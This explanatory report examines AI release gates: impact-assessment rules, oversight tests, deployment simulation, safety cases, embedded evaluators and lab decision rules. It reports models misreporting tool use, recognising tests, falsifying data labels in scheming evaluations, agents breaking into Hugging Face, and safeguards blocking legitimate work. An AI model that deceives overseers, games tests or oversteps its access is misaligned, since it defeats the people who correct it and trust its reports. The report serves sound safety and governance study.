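Canada's federal AI register could have shown how often departments complete impact assessments, but it doesn't link to them. The government released the register on November 28, 2025, to show Canadians where and how departments use AI, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Officials assembled this early version from existing records, including impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and responses to information requests. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law scholar Teresa Scassa observes that assessments are meant to be on the open data portal "(and some are)" and suggests that the register link to them. If each entry also had to give a reason when no assessment existed, anyone could count the systems without one.

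The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposes another remedy. A senior official would approve a summary of how the system meets the directive and send it to the Treasury Board Secretariat before the system goes into production. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview. The summary would at least tell the Secretariat that a system was about to go live, which it might otherwise learn only from the published assessment.

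Systems that departments had built or bought before the June 2025 amendments had a separate compliance deadline of June 24, 2026, according to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from a company that sells help with these assessments. Mabkhout adds that systems from before the directive took effect are exempt unless a department has significantly changed them since April 2020.

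The Treasury Board approves departments' funding and could withhold it as a penalty. Mabkhout thinks any consequences would more likely fall on the responsible assistant deputy minister, and only if somebody chose to impose them. The directive gives the people affected no way to enforce it themselves.

The United States set a firmer consequence, at least on paper. Memo M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, requires agencies to stop using a "high-impact" AI system if they can't meet a set of minimum practices for it. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. The minimum practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to meet them.

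But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by deciding in writing that it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, time-limited pilots can also be exempt if the officer certifies them.

A waiver rule like this can make agencies more honest, because in a real emergency they don't have to pretend they finished the assessment. It also makes compliance figures easy to misread, because an agency that reports no unassessed systems might have assessed them all, waived the requirement for half of them, or decided that few of them were "high-impact". A useful report would give the number of systems assessed, the number waived, and the number classified as high-impact.

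New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, since July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check it for bias within the year before use, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and of different races or ethnicities. It is narrower than an impact assessment but works as a similar release criterion.

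*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports a search of 391 employers' websites that found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many employers had broken the law, because the law applies only to a tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no published audit may use no automated tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be ignoring it.

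In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. Auditors reviewed 32 companies that the city's consumer protection department had already checked, and found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance where the department had found one. The department also relied heavily on complaints, but had received only two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because rejected candidates usually have no way of knowing that software was involved.

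The Canadian and New York governments can count the documents that organisations publish, but neither publishes a reliable count of the systems that should have one. A company with its own gate can avoid this gap by keeping a complete list of its AI features and recording a decision for each, including any decision that no assessment was necessary.

### The paperwork criticism

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst doubts that people would be safer even if every organisation completed its assessments. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Selbst argues that organisations tend to reshape legal duties to suit their own interests. A company's lawyers may treat the assessment mainly as protection against lawsuits, and its managers may treat it as one more task before launch. The document can then be complete and accurate without changing the product.

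Impact assessments have two purposes: to make developers think about harm early, and to give outsiders a record of how developers made their choices. In Selbst's account, assessments can still be useful even if commercial pressure weakens the first purpose, because lawmakers could learn from the record what is technically possible and where stricter rules would help. For that to happen, somebody outside the organisation must be able to read it.

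Emanuel Moss and colleagues raise a different objection in *Assembling Accountability* (2021). They argue that an "impact" is a measurement that stands in for a harm, and that whoever writes the assessment chooses it. A benefits department might measure its system's error rate, but a claimant might care more about going three months without rent money while an appeal is pending. If no claimant takes part in the assessment, that harm may never appear on the form, even if the department answers every question carefully.

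Under Canada's scoring rules, a department could consult nobody and still qualify for the 15% reduction, which could move its system down a level. It needs 62 of the 77 mitigation points, and consultation is worth only 10. The other 67 are for data quality, privacy and other internal measures. The directive separately requires departments to consult their lawyers, but lawyers are unlikely to know how wrongly stopping a benefit affects a household.

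Publication is the usual answer to both objections. It lets journalists, researchers and affected groups challenge an assessment, and it discourages statements that an organisation would be embarrassed to defend. But the Canadian register suggests that publication alone is not enough. Das and colleagues found that its entries describe the technology and its expected efficiency gains but mostly omit how staff use their judgment, what training they receive and how they handle uncertain results. They warn of "visibility without contestability", where people can see that a system exists but learn too little to dispute what it does. They studied only the register's text, so departments may well train staff without mentioning it there, but either way the missing information makes a decision harder to challenge.

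Outside review helps with the problem of self-interest if the reviewer has some independence. New York requires an independent auditor but lets the employer decide whether an audit is necessary. Canada does better by using a standard form for that decision, but the department fills it in. In both cases, outside review begins only after the organisation has classified its own system. Random checks of systems in the lowest tier would help with this too.

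Neither reply means much unless someone can refuse the release. Under New York's law, an employer can publish a hiring tool's poor audit result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The EU requires notification but not approval. Canada's Treasury Board and Microsoft's internal reviewers do have the formal power to withhold approval.

A count of completed assessments doesn't show whether reviewers examined each system carefully or approved it automatically, since both produce the same number of forms. Organisations could publish how many systems their reviewers rejected, how many they sent back for changes, and how many the teams withdrew during the process. A low number of rejections wouldn't prove that the gate was weak, because teams may fix problems before they apply. But if reviewers hadn't rejected a system or asked for changes in several years, it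 would be reasonable to suspect that the assessments were only paperwork.

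## Evidence that a system is safe enough and can be overseen

An impact assessment for the office assistant might list "staff monitor all payments" as a safeguard. Nobody can judge that safeguard without knowing how many payments and staff there will be. A release gate therefore needs evidence that people can oversee the system at the speed it works, and that the system behaves acceptably in tests.

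### Turning "a human oversees it" into a test

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For the Act's listed high-risk uses, both duties start on December 2, 2027.

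Article 14 sets almost no numerical requirements. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people must normally confirm each match. Otherwise, organisations have to choose their own pass marks, and those not covered by the Act can do the same. The pass marks below are examples for the office assistant.

| Criterion | Example of a pass mark | How to check it |
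|---|---|---|
| Who watches | A named person and a deputy, whenever the assistant can act | Compare the staff rota with the assistant's activity log |
| What they can see | The original invoice, the bank details and any recent change to them | Ask a reviewer to explain ten payments from the screen alone |
| How much they can check | At most 200 actions a day each | Plant forged invoices among real ones and count how many reviewers catch |
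| How fast they can stop it | Payments stop within five minutes of an alarm | Run drills without warning, including at night |
| What they can undo | Staff recover a mistaken payment the same day | Send money to a second company account and try to recall it |

Suppose the assistant takes 20,000 actions a day. A reviewer who spends 2.4 minutes on each action can check 200 in an eight-hour shift, so checking all of them would take 100 reviewers. Five reviewers could check 1,000, or 5%.

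If one action in 1,000 is wrong, the assistant makes 20 errors a day, and a random 5% sample contains one of them on average. The sample contains none on about 36% of days (0.95²⁰). Reviewers also miss errors, and if they recognise only 60% of those in the sample, they will find none on about 54% of days.

A random sample is good for estimating how often the assistant goes wrong, but poor at catching individual mistakes. To catch serious mistakes, reviewers have to concentrate on the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose the 20,000 actions consist of 18,500 that staff can easily reverse, such as filing and calendar entries, plus 1,200 emails to outsiders and 300 payments. Eight reviewers could approve every outside email and payment in advance and still have 100 checks left for a random sample of the rest. Five reviewers could cover all the payments but only 700 of the emails.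 The company would then have to hire more reviewers, cap the number of outside emails, or accept the *residual risk* (the risk that remains after safeguards are in place) from the unchecked emails.

Approving every payment in advance also defeats much of the purpose of the update. If the company checks payments afterwards instead, how quickly staff can stop the assistant matters more. The assistant takes 2,000 actions an hour, so if staff need 15 minutes to notice a fault and another 15 to find somebody who can switch the assistant off, it will take 1,000 more actions in the meantime.

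Srivastava (2026) proposes *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system. It lists five things a person needs to intervene: information, time, competence, authority and independence. A junior clerk who must ask the sales director before stopping an AI assistant on a busy day lacks the last two, even if the screen gives the clerk good information.

Srivastava also splits the expected loss from a failure into three factors:

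*expected loss per action = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm despite the controls × average severity of the harm*

Tests of the model mostly measure how often it makes mistakes, while the oversight assessment helps to estimate how many of those mistakes get past the controls. If an AI assistant makes 300 payments a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, and the controls miss 40% of the wrong payments, at an average cost of €2,000 per missed payment, the company should expect to lose €240 a day. Better reviewers could reduce that loss as much as a better model could.

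An average like this can hide a rare but ruinous payment. The formula also leaves out harm from a system that works as intended, and Srivastava warns against putting a price on harms such as discrimination to include them. Nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

### What to test before release

*Capability tests* measure what a system can do, including abilities its developer doesn't want it to have. *Alignment tests* check whether it stays within what people asked it to do. *Safeguard tests* check whether the limits and monitors around it still work when it misbehaves or somebody attacks it.

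For the office assistant, a capability test might check whether it can add a new payee. An alignment test would check whether it adds one without being asked. A safeguard test would have it attempt a €5,000 payment to see whether the bank refuses. A limit that the bank enforces is especially valuable because it works whatever the model does.

In guidance from May 2026, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which claim a test is meant to support. A test of an AI assistant with its bank connection switched off might support a claim about drafting email, but not one about paying invoices.

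The number of tests also limits how low a failure rate testers can claim. If they run *n* independent cases and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. So 300 invoices without a mistake support a claim of fewer than one error in 100, which at 300 payments a day could still mean almost three wrong payments daily. To claim fewer than one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 error-free results on realistic invoices.

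### Forecasting behaviour from past conversations

Developers often test models on prompts that they wrote or selected to provoke failures. These prompts show what can go wrong, but not how often it will go wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a method for estimating that. The technical paper, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describes five steps:

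1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the instructions that AI graders will use to recognise each kind, and count the cases. If the graders flag 30 replies out of 200,000, the forecast is 15 per 100,000.
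5. If the developer releases the model, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step makes the method unusually useful for a gate, because it shows how far to trust the next forecast. OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about tool use and producing banned sexual content. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

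Williams and colleagues also report that the method correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%). These cases include only misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, in banned-content categories that OpenAI's existing tests also cover. Those tests, which reuse prompts that provoked misbehaviour in the past, got seven of the 13 right. Across all the categories the researchers tracked, the new method was right 84% of the time.

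A harder comparison is with the assumption that rates will not change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the real rate than that assumption did in 11 of 20 categories, and the team's preplanned statistical test found no overall advantage (p = 0.66). Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight. These large changes are the most important for a gate to catch, but nobody knows beforehand which categories will have them.

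The GPT-5.4 results deserve more weight than the others because the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the real rates, although it had updated the method after the model's release. They also include the worst forecast, which was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A gate that relied on this forecast and set a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have let the model through.

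The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Until developers can copy the environment that closely, a release criterion needs a wide margin. If the limit is 20 per 100,000 and the forecast is 15, a typical error means the real rate could be anywhere between 10 and 22.5.

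The automated search for new misbehaviour has had one success so far, in hindsight. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before that model's release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If each of the office assistant's 20,000 daily actions counted as a message, a failure at that rate would happen about once every ten days.

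Past conversations are also a poor guide to how an assistant will use new capabilities. The method would suit a vendor that is replacing the assistant's model without changing its permissions. It would reveal much less about the payment feature, because nobody has yet asked the assistant to pay anything. OpenAI's main study also excluded business accounts and conversations with file attachments, and most invoices arrive as attachments.

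Simulating the tools can help, because an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI replayed about 120,000 of its staff's coding sessions, using a second AI model to imitate the tools' responses. At first, an AI judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model more to work with, such as the code as it stood at the time, the judge chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. A vendor could build a simulated bank in the same way, but it would have to invent the payment requests.

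### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass its alignment tests and then misbehave in real use. OpenAI researchers acknowledge that this *test awareness* has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could distinguish tests from real conversations. They showed it records of earlier sessions and asked whether each was a test. It answered yes for at least 98.9% of the records in every group of traditional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It seemed to recognize most of the tests from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

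A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. In tests for *scheming*, where a model covertly works against its overseers, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in about 27% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Simulation therefore appears to remove much of the problem for ordinary chat. But the graders rely on that written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, and future models' reasoning may be harder to read.

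Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, had three days with a near-final version of Astra, the OpenAI model that reached the "Critical" level for hacking. It could read Astra's reasoning on two of those days. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But in 41–51% of samples, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

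At a release gate, a result like Apollo's should count as missing evidence. The developer could allow more time, replay realistic conversations, release the model with fewer permissions, or rely more on safeguards that don't depend on the model's good behaviour, such as the bank's payment limit.

### From evidence to a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones that a reviewer can check separately. The argument is needed because test results alone are not enough to decide whether to release a system.

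For the office assistant, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to pay invoices of up to €500 to suppliers already on file. Part of the case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | When the evidence expires |
|---|---|---|
| It rarely pays the wrong invoice | No errors in 3,000 realistic tests | When the vendor changes the model, or after six months |
| It cannot pay more than €500 | The bank refused every larger payment in testing | When anyone changes the limit or the bank connection |
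| Reviewers notice most forged invoices | They caught 18 of 30 planted forgeries | When their number, workload or screen changes |
| Staff can stop it within five minutes | Three successful drills, one at night | When the rota changes, or after three months |

The layout shows that reviewers missed 12 of the 30 forgeries, so the company is relying heavily on the low payment limit. If a manager later proposes raising the limit to €1,000, this is the row to look at first.

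The expiry column follows Srivastava's proposal. Each piece of evidence gets an expiry date, a record of the exact configuration tested, and a list of the components it depends on. When a component changes, only the evidence that depends on it lapses. A new model would invalidate the 3,000 invoice tests but not the bank's refusals, which could save a team on two-week sprints a lot of retesting. Expiry dates are still necessary because fraudsters change their methods even when the software stays the same.

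The saving depends on correctly listing the components that each piece of evidence relies on. Some are easy to miss: reviewers' success at spotting forgeries, for example, may depend on the model, because a newer model may write more convincing explanations for its mistakes. An organisation that isn't sure whether evidence depends on a component should assume that it does.

A safety case can also look complete while omitting an entire risk. The table does not cover email, so it would look the same even if the assistant regularly revealed salaries to suppliers in its emails. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Someone who did not write the case should therefore check its claims and look for missing ones.

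### Evaluators inside the developers

Developers run most of the tests on their own models and choose which results to publish. Outside evaluators can provide a check, but often under terms the developer sets. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its write-up. METR disclosed this at the top of the write-up, so readers could at least take it into account.

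The earlier exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a better example to follow. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR was able to state publicly that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Most outside testing took place just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a developer uses a model internally. These risks also depend on the company's monitors and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the finished model. Apollo's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem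 arose during development, long before pre-release testing would have begun.

*Embedded evaluators* work inside a company, ideally with the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this approach in September 2026. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

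Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, which is a conflict of interest. The company said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to publish a finding that would delay a launch.

In October, Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like" access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR has six people at Anthropic, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

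OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access on September 12 (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, 2026). Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. For a release decision, the important question is whether the model can launch during the delay.

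On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the groups Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives Transluce staff six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read safety case documents. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the participating staff.

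Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and will list the access requests OpenAI refused. It cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't learn what it found in an unreleased model in time to object to the release. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

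Apollo's assignment resembles the outline of a safety case. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months on whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. As Mowshowitz quotes the plan, they will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
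- Their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't ask for a redaction solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks like contract work. Such work could still make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less evidence for judging whether they are safe.

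The right to disclose limits is already useful. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, December 4, 2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. If that happens, writing "independent evaluators found no problem" in a safety case would be misleading.

Outsiders can also do some checking without special access. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data. Forecasts from public data are therefore too rough to settle a close decision, but they could expose a developer whose published forecast was far too optimistic.

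The terms Transluce published include no power to delay a release. If OpenAI wants the embedded evaluators' work to affect release decisions, it could add a release criterion requiring a written answer to each of their unresolved objections, which the board committee would see before launch.

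## Who decides on release, and by what standard

After the tests and assessments, somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. A written decision rule makes it harder for a committee to discuss the risks, note everyone's concerns and let the launch go ahead without any one person having accepted the risk.

### The decision rule

Under a simple version of the rule, a change goes live only if all of these are true:

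- It meets every release criterion, or has a valid waiver for any criterion it misses.
- The residual risk is below a level that the organisation set beforehand.
- A named person with the power to refuse has signed a record of the decision.
- The deployment system, the software that puts changes into use, has found that record and checked that it matches the version about to go live.

The office assistant shows why the company should set the acceptable risk level first. With the payment volume, error rate and miss rate assumed earlier, and no payment above €500, the company should expect to lose at most €60 a day (300 × 0.001 × 0.4 × €500). Suppose it decided in advance to tolerate €100 a day, so the payment feature passes. If a manager later proposes raising the payment limit to €1,000, the maximum expected loss doubles to €120, and the change fails until reviewers catch a larger share of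 wrong payments. Without a level set in advance, the meeting would be about whether €120 is much worse than €60, and the manager would probably get the higher limit approved.

Money is a poor measure of some harms, so the company may need separate limits for those. It might refuse any release in which the assistant can send medical notes outside the company without a person's approval, even if the expected loss is small.

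One person should sign off on the release, because committee members can each assume that somebody else looked closely. For the assistant, the finance director would be a better choice than a manager whose bonus depends on the launch.

A signed approval does little if an engineer can still switch on payments from an administration screen, so the record should include a fingerprint of the approved configuration. This is a short code computed from the model version, instructions and permissions, and it changes whenever any of them does. The deployment system blocks a change if its fingerprint differs from the approved one. The security controls OpenAI lists for models with "High" capability include a related practice, in which staff authorise, document, test and approve system changes before deployment, and changes to critical infrastructure need more than one approver.

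The release check should apply only to changes that add or widen a capability, because the person on watch at night must be able to switch payments off without waiting for approval.

### Waivers

A *waiver* is recorded permission to pass a gate without meeting one of its criteria. As with the waivers for US agencies, people don't have to pretend they met the criterion.

Suppose the assistant has passed everything except the night-time drill for stopping payments, which hasn't taken place because the engineer who runs it is ill. The company might waive the drill for 14 days and meanwhile let the assistant pay invoices only during office hours. After 14 days, the deployment system would switch payments off unless the drill had taken place, because a waiver that ends only when somebody remembers it can easily become permanent.

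Someone senior to the person who signs releases should grant waivers. Otherwise the signer could remove the conditions on their own decision. The reviewers who set the criterion, the staff on watch, and whoever oversees the gate all need to know about the waiver. Any extension should need approval from one level higher. Some criteria should allow no waiver. For example, the requirement that someone can stop the assistant should never be waived, because no temporary precaution can replace it.

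Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework. In October 2024, it disclosed in the log that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the policy's three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but if it had needed a waiver, someone could have refused to allow the lapses beforehand.

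The people who oversee a gate should also see how many waivers have been granted. If the same criterion is waived repeatedly, either the criterion is bad or the team lacks the people to meet it.

### What a delay is worth

Holding a release costs money, and a company can compare that cost with what the extra review is likely to prevent. Waiting pays if:

*chance of harm × chance that the review catches it × size of the harm > cost of waiting*

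If a product has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of harm, a three-week review with a 60% chance of catching the problem is worth $6 million (0.02 × 0.6 × $500 million). If each week of delay costs $1.5 million, the review costs $4.5 million, so the company should wait. The company would do better to launch without the review if the chance of catching the problem were below 45%. At 30%, for example, the review would be worth only $3 million.

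The quality of the review therefore matters as much as the size of the danger. But a company that gives its reviewers too little time or access can then use the formula to argue that their work isn't worth waiting for.

A review can also be worthwhile in total even if one of its weeks is not. Suppose the review has a 35% chance of catching the problem in the first week, 15% in the second and 10% in the third, making the three weeks worth $3.5 million, $1.5 million and $1 million. If each week costs $1.5 million, the first is worthwhile, the second breaks even and the third loses money. Deciding each week whether to continue would be better than committing to three weeks in advance.

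The 2% is a guess. If the true chance is between 0.5% and 8%, the review is worth between $1.5 million and $24 million. The calculation is most useful for finding which assumption the decision depends on.

A company doing this calculation for itself will usually leave out harm to outsiders. If it would bear only $100 million of the $500 million, through compensation and lost customers, the review is worth $1.2 million to it, and by its own calculation it should launch. Waiting is still the better choice for everyone combined. The company may also leave out what outsiders lose by waiting, such as the chance to fix security flaws with a new model.

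Courts can make a company take account of some of the harm it would otherwise ignore by making it pay damages. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this argument and agrees, but both think liability alone is not enough. Liability works worst for the largest harms because no company can pay more than it owns.

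### Who decides at three developers

The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current on December 2.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the case | Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to deploy | Internal experts, who draft a risk report for colleagues to criticise | Staff, who write a safety case |
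| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Who oversees | A board committee reviews decisions; the board can reverse them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve some decisions | The AGI Safety Council periodically reviews how the framework is working |

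OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a launch. OpenAI lets its leadership decide without the group, so that the group can't "filibuster". Campos and colleagues also wanted advisers who don't make the final decision. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, and members who want to be reappointed may hesitate to advise against a launch. The board can reverse leadership's decision, but that helps only if the board learns of it in time.

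At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer runs the Responsible Scaling Policy and approves deployment decisions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects members of its board. The trust and the board normally learn of a decision after two executives have made it, but they must approve the risk report themselves if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in the case for going ahead. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than with each launch, but it also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

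Google DeepMind makes a model generally available only after a governance body has accepted the safety case for any dangerous capability level the model has reached. One impatient executive would find it harder to overrule a committee than a single decision-maker, but outsiders can't tell which person accepted the risk.

### When rivals are less careful

All three developers allow themselves to relax their safeguards, or adopt fewer, if competitors do less. The argument is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if criminals can get the same help from another.

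In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements in an area if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the wider update divided safety experts, although several praised OpenAI for publishing it.

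This is a kind of waiver, and the duty to announce it is a good feature. But staying slightly above the least careful developer is a low standard. A second weakly protected model also gives attackers another place to look for gaps, so the claim that it adds no meaningful risk would be hard to prove.

Google DeepMind's framework is less specific. It presents the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too.

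According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic removed that unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it added that this situation had not yet arisen.

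The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both concern a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
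- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither commitment applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when a company would be under the most pressure to launch. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and in April it clarified that it remains free to do so. A promise to consider pausing is weaker than a promise to pause, because the company would have to decide under the same pressure that the original promise was meant to guard against.

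Outside ratings of these policies are low. SaferAI, the non-profit that Campos leads, scored companies' risk management in July 2025 and gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, which covers safety work more broadly, gave the same companies C+, C+ and C. Both ratings predate Anthropic's rewrite. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that the new version depends mainly on trust in Anthropic, because the company can change it at any time. He still counted the required approvals among the commitments that matter most.

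Ratings of written policies are weak evidence of what a company will do when a launch is at stake. Three decisions between September and November 2026 are better evidence.

### Three decisions in 2026

OpenAI's framework called for halting further development of any model with "Critical" hacking ability until the company had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but GPT-6 Astra reached it before the update. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. On September 1, it said the safeguards had to cover both people using the model for attacks and the model taking harmful actions on its own. It judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and released Astra two days later.

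The delay produced real changes. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated the test in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. The safeguards could also block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

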